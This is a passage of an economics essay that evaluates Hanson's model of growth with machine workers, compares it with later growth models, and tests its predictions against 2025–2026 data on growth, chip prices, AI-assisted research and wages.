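Hanson's steady 45% growth rate also depends on his choice of product shares, which sum to 0.77 in the baseline. His formula for growth with machine workers divides by 1 minus that sum. If a larger share for general capital raised the sum to 0.85, growth would be 69% a year. At 0.95, output would double every four months. At exactly 1, when doubling every input doubles output, the denominator is zero and no steady growth rate exists.

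Before machine workers, each extra factory has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last. Once investors can build workers, they can double the workers along with everything else, and cheaper computers make each doubling quicker than the one before. Hanson concedes that growth models often favor constant or increasing returns, and he lists his choice of diminishing returns among the reasons he has probably underestimated the effects of machine intelligence.

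Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson here, citing him, but they attribute the diminishing returns to an input in fixed supply, such as land. On that reading, his numbers imply that fixed resources receive 23% of output. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. At 5%, each percentage point of technical progress produces 20 points of growth after full automation, compared with about 1.5 before it, so Hanson's assumption is cautious by this standard.

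Land and energy could still stop the process at some point. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could use about a thousand times as much energy as they do now and build on about a hundred times as much land. Hanson's fast economy, growing at 45% a year, would be a hundred times larger in about ten years, and would then run out of land unless each unit of output needed less of it.

Machines that can do all production work are enough for fast growth, even if research doesn't speed up. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines and people are perfect substitutes and nothing is in fixed supply. The growth rate then depends on how many new machines a machine can build in a year and how much of its output people reinvest. If machines also get better at building machines, growth keeps accelerating.

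Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant returns and no technical progress. They find that growth passes 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", if an AI worker costs about $15,000 and people save at least a fifth of output. The $15,000 rests on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

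### When wages rise and when they fall

Economists agree much less about wages than about growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and no resource is in fixed supply, wages rise rapidly with output. They compare the machines to immigrants with somewhat different skills, who can lower pay in the occupations where they are strongest but raise the total that existing workers earn.

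Wages can still fall if better robots draw investment away from the tools people use. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which investors can either build robots that work alone or buy tools for human workers. As the robots improve, investors put less money into tools, and human workers produce less. If tools account for a third of output in the human sector, human productivity has to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity to keep wages from falling. Wages do even worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, because the growing number of machines takes up more and more of it.

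In another of their models, which they say Hanson's paper helped to inspire, wage growth equals the rate of general technical progress minus the product of the equipment share and the rate at which robots improve. If technology improves at Hanson's 1% a year, robots improve at his 35% for computers, and the equipment share is one half, wages fall by about 16% a year. So wages fall even with constant rather than diminishing returns, though only about half as fast as in Hanson's baseline.

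Full automation isn't necessary for a fall either. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who use a production function much like that of Aghion, Jones and Jones. At first automation raises wages, since workers concentrate on fewer tasks and have more machines to complement them. This lasts as long as there is at least as much capital for each automated task as labor for each human one:

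K/b ≥ L/(1 − b)

Automation can exceed this limit. If the capital stock could do the work of four times the human workforce, automation would reach the limit when machines could do 80% of tasks. Beyond that point there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of them, competing directly with the machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise, then fall, and finally stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek accept that the initial rise is robust, but warn that data from today's economy can't determine the final level, because production functions that fit the same data can imply very different wages after full automation.

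New occupations, which Hanson admitted he had left out of his model, might postpone the fall, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that they could prevent it. People have a limited set of abilities, and a machine with all of them could do the new jobs too.

### Machines that do research

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Hanson's model as an early attempt to quantify AI-driven growth. They give his result as 40% a year, on the order of the rate at which computing improves, but Hanson's paper gives 45%. Computers that halve in price every two years improve by about 41% a year. Hanson's growth rate is close to this only because of his product shares, and slightly larger shares would end the similarity.

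Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They consider nine objections, including regulation, fixed resources, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and judge most of them unlikely to block explosive growth. To block it, regulation would need lasting cooperation between governments that have strong reasons to defect, and Britain's export bans failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. Several of the objections depend on the same elasticity of substitution between tasks, so they would all become stronger if tasks substitute for each other less well than Erdil and Besiroglu expect.

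One of their arguments for explosive growth adds research that speeds up as the economy grows, which Hanson left out of his main model. If 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by r%, growth accelerates without limit when r plus the product shares of everything investors can build exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy. In Hanson's baseline, the product shares add up to 0.52 before machine workers arrive and 0.77 afterwards, so adding r gives 0.84 and 1.09. With ordinary estimates of the returns to research, Hanson's cautious product shares would therefore produce accelerating growth instead of a steady 45%.

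Automating research but not production would raise growth less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if r is a third, the long-run rate of technical progress would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. There could still be a burst of progress during the transition. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling every ten months.

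In computing, r appears to be much higher, perhaps 5 for chips and above 1 for AI software. AI systems that improve their own hardware and software might then set off explosive growth even if people still did all the production work. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among those who raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

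Trammell and Korinek give two reasons for doubt. An inventor profits only until someone finds a better method, so if inventions came much faster, each would earn less and firms would have less reason to pay for them. Research may also need information that comes only from making and using things. Even a huge number of virtual researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply that information, and technology would improve as output grew, as it does in Hanson's learning-by-doing variant.

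## The predictions against growth, wages and computing prices up to 2026

Alongside his model, Hanson cited his study of past growth, which gave a median prediction that the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025. Doubling that fast requires growth of 41% to 100% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, the economy takes 20 to 23 years to double.

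The switch did not happen around 2025, which is fairly weak evidence against Hanson's forecast. His date was a median prediction, so it gave even odds that the switch would come later, and he warned of "large uncertainties" in it. Someone who was certain in 1998 that no such switch would happen by now gave the actual outcome only about twice the probability that Hanson did.

Hanson also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected cheap computers to match the human brain's processing power at around the same date, which made 2025 a favorite year among people who thought only hardware was missing. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Moravec put the brain at about 100 trillion instructions a second. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips could perform about 175 trillion simple operations a second, according to price estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The two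 units aren't strictly comparable. Economic growth didn't jump, so cheap hardware evidently wasn't enough to speed it up.

The curve that Hanson preferred in May 2000 does worse than the dated forecast. It treats the industrial mode as still arriving, so it predicts slowly rising growth. His fitted values imply world growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026. His simpler sum of exponentials implies a steady 4.7%. Actual growth in 2025 and 2026 was below both curves, and further below the one he preferred. Two years are a short test, especially when a war has pushed up oil prices in one of them. Both curves still did better than the hyperbola he fitted for comparison, which predicted infinite output in 2004.

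Ordinary growth figures would also give very little warning of the jump he described. In his illustration of a move to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by only 6% of its previous value in the first year of noticeable change. Today that would mean a rise from 3.5% to 3.7%, half the size of the fall in growth from 2025 to 2026. Within six years of that first sign, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had since two million B.C.

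By March 2023 Hanson expected the transition much later, at some point in the next few centuries. He expected it to last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations or perhaps in a stranger form. A window of several centuries is much more likely to prove right than a median of 2025, but it is also nearly impossible to test.

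*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone much more worried than Hanson about human extinction, objects that he has no rule for when to extrapolate from past growth. It gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb on New York, which would disrupt the economy faster than any earlier transition did. To work out whether the bomb could kill everyone, people would study its effects rather than the history of economic growth. Hanson answered that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates of change.

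Hanson could have given a better answer by pointing to his 1998 model, which starts from a cause, as the critic asks. That cause is machine workers that investors can buy, and the model derives a growth rate from it without using the history of growth modes. The failure of the dated forecast therefore doesn't weaken the model.

### What would count as machines doing most jobs

The model's main prediction applies only once machines do most jobs, and they do not yet. Hanson's job continuum suggests tracking automation by how income divides between computers and human workers, because every type of job has the same weight in output. When machines do half of all job types, total income from computers equals total income from human work. The product shares in the 1998 baseline correspond to machines doing about 7% of job types.

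Counting automated tasks is a poor substitute for this test. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in American private business by 2023, but workers still received 58% of the income, so the condition had not been met.

Machines are far from earning as much as people, although we can't infer much from that about how soon they might. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026. That was less than 0.05% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. But Anthropic's spending was quadrupling every year, and if that somehow continued, it would reach a quarter of today's world output in under five years.

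Growth much faster than the economy's probably won't continue. Hanson pointed out in 2000 that many processes grow this fast, and that almost all of them slow down when the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. He expected a new growth mode to exist on a small scale long before it affected the economy as a whole.

According to Epoch AI, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled about every nine months. The machine population in Hanson's fast economy grows at about the same rate, doubling every ten months, but the actual economy still takes two decades to double.

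### Computer prices

Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, and this has held up well. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years (90% confidence range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use theoretical peak performance and leave out the cost of the rest of the server, so actual gains could be quite different.

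Progress was a little slower before that. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically used, and 2.95 years for the top chips at any given time.

The model's growth rates depend heavily on how fast computer prices fall. The table varies only the speed of that price decline and keeps Hanson's other baseline values.

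| Computer prices | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fall | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Halve every 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Halve every 1.7 years (AI chips since 2023) | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |
| Fall fivefold every year | 9.6% | 193% | 4 months |

In Hanson's model, machine workers would raise growth by only about half, from 2.9% to 4.3%, if computer prices stopped falling. Most of the explosive growth in the model comes from the continuing fall in those prices.

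The last row matters because the price of a given level of AI ability is falling much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of text from AI models also fell roughly fourfold a year, from about $30 per million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

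Hanson counted software with computers if its price fell like that of hardware, and with other capital if it didn't, so AI software now belongs with computers. But if the price of everything in his 2% computer share fell fivefold each year, the world economy in the model would grow at almost 10% a year before any machine workers arrived. The actual economy is growing at about 3%, so the fivefold price cuts must either apply to a much smaller part of the economy or overstate how much more useful the software has become.

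There is some reason to suspect the second. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) again estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold each year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. The article responds to Toby Ord, who argues that recent models do harder tasks largely by producing longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that this cost falls over time. If the fastest price cuts continue, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

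That example is close to Hanson's account of how the price of a machine worker falls below the human wage. But his account depends on the price of a machine that can do a whole job, and the frontier models closest to doing that are getting more expensive to run.

Memory chips are a clearer problem for the model. AI data centers have made them scarce, and *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. Hanson's model takes the path of computer prices as given, so investors can buy any number of machines without raising the price. The shortage might last only until new chip factories open, but those take years to build, and a three-year delay is long in an economy that doubles every 18 months.

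### AI research done by AI

Hanson also assumed a fixed rate of technical progress, which now looks harder to defend, at least for software. In September 2026 OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own AI research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

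That November, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported the same month that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Those tasks mostly involve software.

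This speeds up research much less than one might expect from the success rates. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, but spending doesn't measure how much research gets done.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays less than list price. Even so, by the income test, machines may already do a substantial part of the work at OpenAI, though they do very little of it in the economy as a whole.

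In Hanson's equations, AI research raises growth much more by making computers cheaper than by improving general technology. If general technology improves by 2% a year instead of 1%, growth in the fast economy rises from 45% to only 49%, but if computer prices fall one and a half times as fast, it rises to 65%. Most of the evidence so far is about AI improving software and AI itself, the kind of progress that affects growth most in the model. This evidence supports Hanson's description of his fixed rates as conservative, provided that machines eventually do most jobs.

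### Jobs and wages

Scholl and Hanson (2020), in *Testing the automation revolution hypothesis*, studied 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They found that the job features that best predicted automation had not changed over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated did not see systematic changes in pay or employment. They concluded that no automation revolution had begun, and that workers might have little to fear from one.

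The second conclusion is too strong. In Hanson's model, workers can move between jobs and all earn the same wage, so automating one job has no particular effect on pay in that job. Wages fall in all jobs at once, and only when machines can do most of what people do. A study that compares jobs with one another during the slow phase could not detect this effect. The study also ends before today's language models arrived.

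By 2026, machines appeared to be substituting for some young beginners, but this was far from a general fall in the demand for human work. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026.

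Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide over time. Her figure combines jobs that AI improves with jobs that it downgrades or eliminates, so it is of limited use in testing Hanson's argument, which depends on the difference. Jobs that AI improves push wages up, while the others can push them down.

Rising wages also give little reason to prefer Hanson's model to other views, and another decade of them would not change that. The model predicts rising wages for as long as machine workers cost too much to buy, but so do models with strong bottlenecks and people who think AI is a minor technology.

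### Better signs of a coming jump

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs that computing could push growth sharply upward. He argued that this depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, capital's share of income should rise toward 100%, productivity growth should accelerate, and people should spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

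Capital's share of income is the most useful of these signs for judging Hanson's model. In his example of a four-year transition, labor's share falls by two-thirds, while in the model of Aghion and colleagues it can hold steady as automation continues. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business, capital's share rose by only seven percentage points in the 73 years to 2023, so nothing like Hanson's transition had begun by then.

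AI's effect on productivity is not yet clear. In October 2026 the IMF thought AI had so far boosted demand, through spending on chips and data centers, and that it remained to be seen whether productivity would follow, as Hou Xintong (2026) reported in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. For example, the IMF expected South Korea's economy to grow 3.3% in 2026 because foreigners were buying its semiconductors, and those sales would raise growth whether or not the chips were ever used to do people's jobs. The IMF also warned that investment could fall sharply if investors lost confidence in AI's profits.

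Productivity data should eventually show which forecasts are more accurate, because the forecasts differ so widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. An addition of 0.1% would be too small to detect among ordinary fluctuations, but even 3% would roughly double world growth.

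Another quantity in Hanson's equations worth measuring is how much better people are than machines at the jobs machines are just taking over. If computer prices halve every two years while wages rise 2.8% a year, this advantage must grow by about 45% a year as automation moves into harder jobs. Economists could estimate it by comparing the cost of the same finished work done by a person and by an AI system, in occupations where employers have just begun to switch.
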